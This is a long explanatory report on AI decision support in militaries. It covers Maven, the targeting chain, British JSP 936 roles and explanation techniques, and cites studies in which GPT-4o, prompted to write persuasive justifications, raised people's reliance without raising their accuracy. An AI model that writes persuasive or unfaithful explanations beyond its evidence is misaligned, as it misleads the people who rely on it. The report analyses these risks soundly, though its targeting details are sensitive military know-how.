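# AI decision support in the armed forces: who relies on it, what each of them needs, and who is responsible

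## What is an AI decision support system, and how does its output become a military decision?

A decision support system is software that processes data to inform a person's decision. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s for tasks ranging from logistics to air defence, and many are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into it. The newer systems sort intelligence, propose targets, compare plans and draft staff papers. The operator is the person who works directly with the software, entering inputs and reading outputs. The decision-maker is the person who decides on the basis of the output, and is often several ranks above the operator and may never use the software.

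Early systems followed rules written by people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how they relied on intricate decision trees, to which programmers gradually added specialist knowledge. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an engineer who doubts the answer can read the formula.

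A learned model has no such formula to read. Developers feed the program a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes the rule for what a tank looks like from above. A finished image model may be just as repeatable as the old formula when given the same picture twice, but it is harder to inspect. Engineers normally trace each requirement down to the code that meets it and back up again. In machine learning that trace often breaks at the lowest level, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It then becomes hard to show that the software does what its owner asked for. The advantage for armed forces is that learned models can handle inputs too varied for anyone to write rules about.

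An autonomous weapon, in the definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision support system only produces an output, such as a box on a map or a ranked list, and a person decides what to do about it. This distinction can be hard to apply. In the 1980s the United States fielded two air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, whose operators could switch them to engage incoming missiles automatically, so the same equipment could fit either description. The distinction is also unclear for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that fuses data and manages targets for the US military. Palantir officials insist that clicking a button to send coordinates to a jet does not release a munition. But General Christopher Donahue, a four-star US Army commander, answered "Oh, absolutely" when the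 journalist Katrina Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system, as Hvylya reported from an investigation in WIRED.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises a different objection, that these systems shape the choice before a person considers it, so a human decision at the end proves less than it seems to. This seems right, but it is an objection to what people infer from the definition, which specifies who releases force but not how much of the deciding that person did.

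### Four kinds of work

Most of the larger systems are platforms that host several models. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines them by what the whole platform does: it takes in data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its data with other users and connects directly to other military systems. The AI in these platforms does four main kinds of work.

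Object detection in imagery matured first. Maven's computer-vision models scan satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An analyst then reviews each box.

The next step is to combine and rank reports. An officer who directs artillery for an army corps might get a single list of likely threats, in order of priority, with the units best placed to engage each one. The list can draw on many feeds; Maven took in 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. The list can also count one vehicle twice or rank an old report above a newer one.

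A third use is predicting or comparing courses of action. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target and compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. These comparisons rest on physics and arithmetic. More ambitious tools generate whole plans, which also require assumptions about the enemy. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such tool, the experimental COA-GPT.

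Language models can also draft text. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using one to write the "special instructions" that accompany each day's orders to air crews, because people read that document and its wording varies. They would use conventional software for the orders themselves, which have a rigid format.

### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a farm building. NATO doctrine defines a target broadly, as almost any area, object or person against which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States uses a narrower definition, but the launcher is a candidate under both. The following account combines American procedures, which differ between services and run much faster for a target that appears without warning.

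The sensor supplies an image with a time and a place, but the image doesn't show what was outside the frame or under the roof, or what happened before and after the drone passed. For years many proposals ended at this stage because drones in Iraq and Afghanistan collected footage that no analyst ever watched. Automated detection removes this unintended limit on the number of proposals.

The detection model draws a box around an object and labels it with a category, such as "launcher". Frames without a box may never be looked at again. The box usually comes with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to its label. In a common design, the model computes a raw score z for every label it has learned and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for label i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels. The model still has to assign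 one of the known labels to an object of a kind absent from the training data, and it may do so with a score of 0.95.

A score of 0.9 is accurate only if about 90 per cent of the detections with that score, in the conditions at hand, are correct. If 1,000 launcher detections score 0.9 and only 700 are correct, the score overstates the model's accuracy by twenty percentage points, and a user cannot tell this from the score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these estimates "often dubious" because classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Even an accurate score measures only how likely the label is to be correct, not whether anyone may lawfully attack the launcher. If the software hides detections below a chosen score, whoever set that threshold has stopped some proposals without seeing them.

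The analyst reviews the box, compares it with other sources such as radar or intercepted signals, and adds an identification that a person is prepared to vouch for. The process ends if the analyst rejects the label. When the analyst confirms it, the earlier doubt tends to be lost, because the analyst need not pass on the score, the blurred frame or the other things the object might have been.

Targeting staff then open a folder on the launcher. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes a US manual that requires the folder to have entries on collateral damage, meaning expected harm to civilians and their property, and on what intelligence the force would gain or lose by striking. The folder can go to vetting only once it has these entries, and intelligence agencies may then decline to approve it. Planners give the target a place on a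 prioritised list and match it to a weapon, a step they call weaponeering. The choice of weapon depends on the effect they want. For example, making a building unusable for a week takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside.

By this stage, the target's folder has become an entry on a target list. For planned air strikes, the American cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, and the list closes 36 hours before the strikes begin. Staff can remove a target or move it to the no-strike list. But planners have long kept these lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that someone working from an outdated copy can cause civilian harm by striking a place that colleagues had already removed. A shared system would solve the problem of outdated copies, but it could still contain an outdated entry that nobody had corrected. According to Defense One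 (2026), in the last stages one directorate turns the database of targets into a war plan and another writes the orders to flying units. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

Legal advisers judge whether a strike would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. For targets that emerge at short notice, the U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* has them consider whether the target data are sufficient and accurate, and whether the right authority has approved the strike. They have no veto, because the commander makes the decision, but their advice can send that decision to someone more senior. A former Navy lawyer who advised strike cells explains in Lawfare that this may be required when collateral damage is likely. A lawyer who has only the folder can assess only the information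 that others have put in it.

The commander adds purpose and priority, and may refuse, wait, ask for another look or order a different weapon. The resulting order omits nearly all the reasoning behind it. Once a human approves, Maven can send the target and the fire order directly to an artillery unit. The scene may have changed by then. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, notes that forces may fixate on the target and miss civilians who pass by, and suggests using object detection to alert them to these civilians.

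Several people can therefore stop the launcher proposal or send it back, but they may not have time to. General Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, recalled in Breaking Defense (2021) that in Afghanistan "the lawyer always got a say" and that the discussion took a while. He warned that commanders in a faster war would not have thirty seconds to gather around a map. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven's capacity is 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from about 1,000 without them. One person reading all 5,000 over a full 24 hours would have about seventeen seconds for each.

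### Where the advice stops being reliable

Careful checking helps most when the checkers know what kind of error to look for. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out a framework for this. Commanders can use it to examine a system's scope, its data and the way people work with it. CSET based the framework on a survey of mostly American products, without knowing exactly how they worked, so it relies on known weaknesses of the technology rather than measurements of fielded systems.

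One weakness of these systems is that they may perform poorly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a milder case from exercises with Maven, in which soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. But Probasco and colleagues point out that operators cannot always see such a decline.

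Engineers deal with this by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions that a system was designed for and in which its makers have shown that it works. For the launcher detector, the domain might be daylight images of farmland, above a certain resolution, taken in clear or lightly clouded weather. JSP 936 requires teams to define the approved domain clearly, test the AI at the edges of the domain, demonstrate safe behaviour outside it, and monitor the surroundings during use in case they move outside it. When the armed forces buy a civilian robot or vehicle, they must also identify the conditions that war adds to the domain, especially enemy interference. A domain is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image detector, because weather and resolution can be measured, but there is no obvious way to measure the range of questions a staff officer might type.

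Data can be incomplete or misleading even within the system's intended domain. Some friendly units report poorly because their communications are weak, while a busy sensor can draw too much attention to the area it covers. Enemies hide, and some plant false evidence. Rare events may also provide too few examples for a model to learn from. There are masses of social media posts, for example, but a few hundred uprisings at most. In such cases, according to CSET, traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than a model.

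Unclear scope is as much a fault in how people deploy a system as in the software. The CSET paper raises concerns about products that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify units, analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to a drone. Users cannot easily tell from a conversational interface which of these tasks anyone has tested. In the paper's best example, a language model that condenses reports may serve a trained intelligence officer well, because the officer can spot a missing indicator or an invented detail. The risk becomes unacceptable when a senior commander without that background uses the same software.

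Some questions remain uncertain however much data is collected. After tossing a fair coin 10,000 times, you would know its chance of landing heads to within about a percentage point, but the next toss would be as uncertain as the first. "What will the enemy do next?" is partly a question of this kind. CSET compares it to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. That is arguably harder than predicting a coin toss, because an opponent who suspects a prediction can act to defeat it. Where a ballistic missile will land is more predictable because physics governs its path. Research cited by CSET found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated, meaning properly checked against reality.

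Better language models may ease one of these limits by inventing fewer facts. In July 2026, however, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still listed invented facts as a risk, and added that operators generally have no tool to warn them when an output is likely to be wrong. No improvement in the model will supply records of battles that have not been fought or of choices the enemy has not yet made.

Wrong advice is also harder to notice than a malfunctioning machine. When a robotic vehicle misjudges a turn and hits something, the error is immediately obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that the output of digital systems is typically not physical, so incorrect behaviour "may be more subtle", and gives the example of a credible but false text that leads an operator into a poor decision. A false summary has the same grammar and layout as a true one, and its consequences appear later and elsewhere,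 after other people have made further decisions. Even the check after a strike can miss the error, because an image of a destroyed building shows that the weapon worked but not whether the building was the right target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes these errors even harder to catch. JSP 936 advises teams to identify other sources of information wherever an AI gives an operator advice, and to have a subject expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions. Both provisions use the word "should", which in that policy indicates good practice rather than an obligation.

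## Who now uses or relies on these systems?

JSP 936, the British policy that recommends those checks, also requires project teams to identify everyone who will interact with a system or be affected by it. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the army, navy, air force and civilian ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence had issued JSP 936 internally by May 2024, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, and it released Part 1 to the public that November.

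Part 1 applies to staff of any rank and covers AI that the UK Ministry of Defence builds or buys for a specific defence need, from early research to disposal. It explicitly includes software that compares courses of action or plans logistics. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must make a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance. It is less clear how closely practice matches the policy. The ministry described the policy as an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Two months before publication, the ministry's ethics panel heard that the new senior officers were all "in the foothills", according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*.

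### Six groups in British policy

A footnote in Part 1 lists designers, operators, end users, regulators, civilians and allied forces as examples of stakeholders. Part 2 contains a more systematic tool, but the public cannot access it, according to the training page *Supporting Resources*. The tool's six headings appear in a public training card, *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, which the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped create.

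The rocket launcher beside the farm building can illustrate all six roles. Creators make the system, and the card also counts its owners, buyers and maintainers as creators. Here they include the data scientist who trained the detection model and the procurement manager who bought it. The operator is the analyst who reviews the yellow box. The executor, the British term for a decision-maker, is the commander who decides on the strike. Decision-subjects are the people affected by that decision, here the launcher's crew and anyone living on the farm. Data-subjects are people whose data was used to train the model, such as someone who once posted a photograph of a similar launcher online. Examiners audit, test or investigate the system, such as an engineer who tests the detector before anyone uses it or a lawyer who investigates the software's part in a mistaken strike.

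One person can hold two of these roles. The card lists intelligence analysts as both operators and executors. The launcher example shows why, since an analyst who confirms the box passes information to someone else, but one who rejects it makes the decision that ends the process. The card also lists data scientists as both creators and examiners, which is more worrying because people who test their own work may miss the same problems they missed while building it. Part 1 describes a separate team that uses its own data to verify a model.

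According to the card, project teams can consult some of these people far more easily than others. A team can ask the ministry's own employees, who are the decision-subjects when software allocates career postings, but it cannot ask enemy soldiers. Part 1 still requires teams to assess the system's impact on everyone it affects, including "targets of military action".

The six headings almost certainly come from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which argues that anyone asking whether a machine learning system is interpretable should also ask who has to interpret it. The paper proposes the same six roles, with the same names in the same order, and several of the card's definitions closely follow the paper's. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research. The card doesn't credit the paper, so the link is inferred from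 these similarities.

One of the paper's examples is an operation to kill or capture someone whom the software has helped to recognise. Military analysts operate the system, the mission commander is the executor, and the jurors of a later tribunal are the examiners. The decision-subject is "the target, or agent identified as the target", wording that also covers someone identified by mistake. The British card adds procurement managers to the creators. Its sample examiners are data scientists, lawyers and policy advisers, who could all be ministry employees and so less clearly independent than a tribunal's jurors.

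Tomsett and colleagues also discuss bank loans, treating the senior employees who set the rules as the executors because the counter staff only tell customers the result. By the same reasoning, a headquarters that fixes in advance which detections count as targets is making a decision, even if a junior officer approves each strike.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based schemes divide people too coarsely, treat roles as fairly static, and tend to confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detailed view of a model as the engineer who built it but lack the engineer's training. These objections apply with some force to the military, where people change posts every few years. The six groups also have no obvious place for the targeting lawyer, who advises on the strike but does not decide it, and who neither operates nor audits the software.

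### Business groups and integrators

In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams and suppliers follow JSP 936. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook sorts the people who deliver an AI system into business, technical and user groups. It stresses that all three should have a say, so that teams test a system from operational and technical perspectives. It also covers senior staff, such as chief data officers and training managers, who decide whether a team has usable data or trained people. The six-part scheme gives them little attention. But the handbook's groups include only people involved in delivery, so they leave out the family on the farm and the tribunal.

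*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes between developers, integrators and users. Developers create the AI, integrators fit it into the existing systems of an armed force or government, and users work with it. Integrators may be project managers, systems engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use equipment. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht compare them to the engineers who created the aircraft carrier. Navies already had ships, aircraft and rope, but no plane landed on a moving ship until 1917, and such landings became routine only after further inventions, such as arrestor gear.

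In the British card, the company that trains a model and the integrator, the team that connects it to military data, would both be creators. Separating them matters because the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on which data it receives and how a screen presents the result. It also makes clear that a minister or general can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who works on contract, so Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) worry that integrators will keep quiet about problems. In the US, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office appeared to lead this work, according to a preprint of their paper. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, Newsroom America reported.

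The drawback is that "users" is a broad group, covering politicians, commanders and advisers of every sort. It combines the operator who sees a confidence score with the decision-maker who never does. The British scheme is the better starting point for working out who relies on a system, provided that it also includes integrators and the deployer (the force or ministry that approves a system and sets the rules for its use).

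### Maven's growth from drone video to 100,000 users

Maven shows how quickly these groups can expand. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 for analysts who watched surveillance footage, to help them find objects and people in it. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project who became the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled people staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, getting tired and missing things. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes how the software later gained shared maps, target tracking and weapon recommendations, which made it useful to planners and commanders as well.

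In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for Maven. The work would initially cover five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought its own version in 2025. By March 2026 all 11 US combatant commands were using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

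On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with more stable funding, by the end of September. His memo set almost two dozen tasks, including the transfer of Maven's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to a programme office under the AI chief. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco of CSET thought the timeline "aggressive" for a programme that had grown so much so quickly. DefenseScoop asked all 11 commands whether the transition might disrupt their work. Northern Command and Transportation Command expected no problems, and the other nine gave no substantive answer.

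James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven Smart System users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 on 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war on Iran, which began between those dates. These are round figures from an official who was promoting the system, and they don't separate people who depend on Maven every day from people who have logged in once.

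By September 2026 Maven also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), so some of its users may never see a target. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). With a single system, staff don't have to compare several screens that disagree, but they also lose the useful warning that a disagreement can provide.

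Access then spread down the ranks. From 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps allowed personnel "at any echelon" in the units covered to have a Maven account on any network they may use, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Each command must also name an implementation lead and identify that lead's counterparts at the levels above and below. These leads do the work of integrators without the title. Maven was first meant for video analysts, but a four-star headquarters and a junior marine can now look at the same data, and their abilities to judge it are very different.

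### Chatbots and political leaders

General-purpose chatbots have an even wider range of users, because they aren't limited to a single military task. The UK Ministry of Defence has one called ChatMOD. The Defence AI Centre divides staff into five types of learner. The most basic type, "AI Explorers", includes all employees, who need enough AI fluency to use tools like ChatMOD, according to Deloitte's *Defence AI*. The ministry also wants as many people as possible to have access to experimental AI tools, and plans to set AI objectives for all its civil servants, according to its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*.

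JSP 936 excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where "the risk associated with the resulting material is low". The policy can therefore apply to a chatbot when an officer uses it to summarise intelligence reports but not when the officer uses it to draft an invitation. In practice, the user will often be the first person to judge the risk. Even when the software is out of scope, the policy makes users responsible for security and for checking the output.

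People can also rely on chatbots without noticing. A commander who has never opened ChatMOD can receive a paper that a staff officer wrote with its help. JSP 936 requires in-scope documents and images to state clearly that AI was used in producing them, and its own foreword carries such a notice. Later readers will see the notice only if each person who copies a paragraph into the next briefing copies the notice too. Guidance has begun to address these readers. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026) is written for commanders and decision-makers who will use AI rather than build it.

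Political leaders are the most distant from these systems. Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, on advice from officers, intelligence analysts and lawyers. AI may have contributed to that advice at several points, by detecting vehicles for a junior analyst, finding a pattern in enemy communications for a more experienced one, or proposing the scenarios at the end of the briefing. A leader who reads only the briefing cannot tell which of these contributions AI made.

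Müller and colleagues explain why such advice is especially hard to get right. Governments rarely decide to go to war, and each decision typically involves a new enemy, so developers have few relevant examples to train a model on. Integrators can test a design with only a handful of leaders, who change with each term of office. After a decision, nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. This analysis rests on reasoning and a hypothetical example, so it does not show how often leaders already receive AI-assisted advice.

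The paper includes one real case of senior people adopting technology without help. In 2025, US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen on Signal, a consumer messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The chat involved no AI advice, but a leader could start consulting a commercial chatbot just as easily.

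Ministers can also help decide whether a system enters service. Under JSP 936, projects with the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A minister might therefore approve a system and later rely on its output.

### Time and power in each role

The people who see the output most directly tend to have the least time and the least control over the software. An operator can reject a detection in seconds but cannot retrain the model that keeps producing it. JSP 936 requires the force to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it, but doesn't specify who must make that decision. An operator who spots a fault therefore depends on a supervisor, an integrator or a senior officer to act on the report.

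The table below adds integrators, deployers and several kinds of adviser and decision-maker to the British groups. The times are rough estimates. When a target appears without warning, the times for everyone in the strike process are closer to the short end of the range.

| Role | Contact with the system | Decision taken | Time available | Power to change or stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
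| Operator | Enters inputs and reads outputs | Which outputs to accept, correct or pass on | Seconds to hours | Can reject an output and report a fault; cannot change the model |
| Staff officer | Uses the system or receives its products | Which targets or plans to recommend | Minutes to about three days | Can drop a proposal or seek other sources |
| Legal adviser | Often sees only the target folder | What to advise on the law and the rules of engagement | Minutes to days | No veto; advice can send a decision to a more senior commander |
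| Commander | Shared displays, briefings or none | Whether to approve, refuse, wait or ask for more | Minutes to days | Can refuse a proposal and may limit use within the command |
| Political leader | Usually none; reads or hears advice | Whether to use force; sometimes whether to approve a system | Hours to months | Can end a programme or overrule its integrators |
| Developer | Builds and updates the model or software | Which data, design and default settings to use | Weeks to years | Can change the model; power over use depends largely on the contract |
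| Integrator | Connects the model to data, screens and procedures | What users see and which data the model receives | Days to months | Can change settings and connections; senior users can overrule |
| Deployer | Sees test results and reports | Whether to field the system, and under what rules | Months, or hours after a serious fault | Can restrict or withdraw it |
| Examiner | Tests it, or studies its records afterwards | Whether the evidence supports the claims made for it | Days to years | Usually recommends; can block use only with specific authority |
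| Decision-subject | None | None within the system; an enemy may try to hide or deceive it | Often no warning | None |
| Data-subject | None, though the model learned from their data | Whether to object, if they know | No fixed limit | May have a legal right to deletion, which may not alter a model until retraining |

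## What does each of these people need to have explained?

An operator may have seconds to judge an output while an investigator may have years, so an explanation that suits one will often be useless to the other. Different people may also want different kinds of explanation. Suppose the detection model has labelled the vehicle beside the farm building a rocket launcher. The analyst might ask why the model gave that label to this picture. The commander, who must decide how far to rely on the detector all month, would do better to ask how it behaves in general, and might learn that it often mistakes timber lorries for launchers at dusk. An intelligence officer might ask where the data came from, meaning which drone took the picture and when, or which pictures the model learned from.

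*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". Engineers call the origin of data its provenance. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An analyst who knows which pixels produced the label may still not know how often such labels are wrong, and even with a known error rate of 5 per cent, can't tell from that rate whether this label is one of the errors. Even if both answers are correct, the picture may be three days old and the launcher may have left.

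Martens and colleagues also point out that people can confuse an explanation of a model's output with an explanation of the world, which matters a good deal in targeting. A bank's model may reject a loan applicant because of something that merely tends to accompany bad debts, which would explain the rejection but not why she is a bad credit risk. Similarly, the reason a model labelled a vehicle a launcher may be a poor reason to believe that it is one.

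Understanding is one of the UK Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI, but its policy, JSP 936, sets no single standard of explanation. Project teams must work out how much each group has to understand to act responsibly, based on what that group does with the system, and explanations should suit each group's needs. The policy also recommends that models explain their outputs and give measures of uncertainty in a form each group can understand, with separate views if necessary. Teams must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account, and where these prevent full disclosure, they should find another way to help people understand the system.

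The policy's detailed rules are mandatory for data but only advisory for single outputs. Teams must record the history of data from its collection to its entry into the AI, and must document the origin of everything used to train and test the model. But JSP 936 says it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in terms a person can follow. It relies on testing instead, on the ground that people can understand a system's overall performance and risk even when they cannot explain any one output. This is a reasonable basis for approving a system, but it gives less help to an officer with one doubtful picture on the screen.

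### A fishing boat seen through a periscope

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through such a case. A submarine on a surveillance mission raises a mast that scans the whole horizon. Software finds three vessels, which matches an earlier sonar scan, and labels two of them civilian. It cannot tell whether the third is civilian or military, so it draws a red box around that vessel and shows a warning with its confidence in each label and the harm that a mistake in either direction could cause.

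The officer clicks a button to analyse the problem, and the software logs the click. The screen now shows a heatmap for each label, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that contributed most to that label. The front of the boat contributed most to the military label. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon used for whaling, and concludes that this is a fishing boat. The boat is still close and heading towards the submarine, so the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

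To show that the scenario was technically realistic, the researchers proposed a classifier trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships, and demonstrated it on a photograph they had chosen of a whaling ship. It scored "training ship" highest, at 28 per cent, followed by "patrol boat" at 20 per cent. If the scores add up to 100 per cent, the other 18 classes shared the remaining 52 per cent, so the model was much less certain than if it had been choosing between only two labels. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest that whaling boats were missing from its training data, so it may also have had no correct label to give. They treat "training ship" as a rather civilian class, although navies own training ships too.

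The heatmaps came from a technique called RISE, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The software makes thousands of copies of the picture, hides random patches in each, and runs every copy through the model. A pixel's importance for a label is the average score for that label across the copies in which the pixel was visible. If the patrol-boat score averages 0.15 when the harpoon is visible and 0.06 when it is hidden, the harpoon shows up brightly on the patrol-boat map. Other techniques trace the score back through the model's internal calculations, which requires access that a supplier may not give.

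In this example the heatmap helped by drawing the officer's attention to something a person could examine and name, but it did not identify the harpoon. A deck gun in the same place could have produced much the same bright patch, and the officer would then have needed the zoom and some knowledge of ships to reach the opposite conclusion. An experienced submariner might also have looked at the bow without the heatmap. The scenario is an illustration by people who build such systems, and there was no trial comparing officers who had the heatmap with officers who had only the zoom.

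### How other explanations work and fail

Heatmaps can also mislead. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a model's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked convincing because it highlighted the face of the dog in the picture, but the heatmap for "transverse flute" was almost identical. Anyone who had seen only the first would have thought that the model was using the right features for the right reasons. Showing maps for several labels side by side, as the periscope display does, gives the user a chance to notice such similarities.

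Uncertainty estimates help a user decide when to look again. Besides showing the raw score, developers can train several models separately and measure how much they disagree, or have the software list every label it cannot rule out. With such a list, the officer might see "patrol boat, training ship or tug" instead of one name. In another scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, software guarding a military camp detects a group of people but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer turns a camera on them and finds children at play. The estimate was useful because the officer had a better sensor and time to use it. Such estimates fail when all the models were trained on the same incomplete data and give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

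A contrasting case, which researchers call a counterfactual, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For a rejected loan, it might be an extra $200 of monthly income. For the boat, the software could remove the harpoon from the image and show whether the patrol-boat score falls. People often find contrasts easier to follow than a list of weights, but one output usually has many possible contrasts, so someone has to choose which to show. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, and conceals that being a man would have been enough. Contrasts can also reveal the threshold for a decision, which may be awkward for a bank but, for an armed force, would show any enemy who obtained the explanation how to avoid detection.

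Source trails link each statement in an output to the report, image or signal behind it, and give its time and origin. They are most useful for summaries and ranked lists, because the reader can open the original. But the original may not support the statement, and three reports that seem to agree may all repeat one informant. JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources. These should come with their own provenance, partly to show how much influence the AI may have on the decision.

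Language models can produce the most readable kind of explanation, a paragraph of reasons. They write text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what comes before it. If a model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow cannot have produced it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, but so can features of the prompt that the reasons never mention. A reader cannot tell from the prose whether an explanation is what Martens and colleagues call "unfaithful", meaning inconsistent with the model or the data. Such an explanation might, for example, cite an applicant's steady employment although the model never used that information.

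The reasons an AI model gives can be only loosely tied to its prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the US Army's research laboratory took part. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted facts about people from short descriptions and was told to justify each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction was the same in all three styles in 56 of 58 cases in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other. In those cases only the force of the argument changed, so a commander who took strong wording as a sign of strong evidence would have been responding to the style the prompt asked for.

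### Do explanations improve decisions?

Marusich and colleagues then tested how these justifications affected people's decisions. They recruited 320 people online and asked each to judge 20 cases, such as whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and the others also saw a justification in one of the three styles. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but those who read justifications followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The tasks were civilian, the participants were not experts, and GPT-4o is now an old model. However, the experiment measured decisions, whereas many studies of explanation only ask people whether they felt well informed.

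An explanation can make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 per cent of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence nevertheless rose when they saw the explanation. The test statistics suggest a sample of only about 27 people, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

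*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a slightly more favourable result. Its experiment measured appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice for each type of input, which many military displays could adopt. Separate advice made participants measurably less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, so giving more detail about where advice comes from is not always safer.

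In a larger review, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This seems at first to contradict the findings above, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

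Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose people choose between two labels with advice from an AI that is right with probability a, and explanations make them d more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy gains d × a from the cases where the AI is right and loses d × (1 − a) from the cases where it is wrong, a net change of d × (2a − 1). If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 2 points, even though they are no better at recognising errors. If conditions change and the AI is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same explanations lower their accuracy by 1 point. An average benefit in testing could therefore hide a harm in the conditions where an armed force most needs its operators to object.

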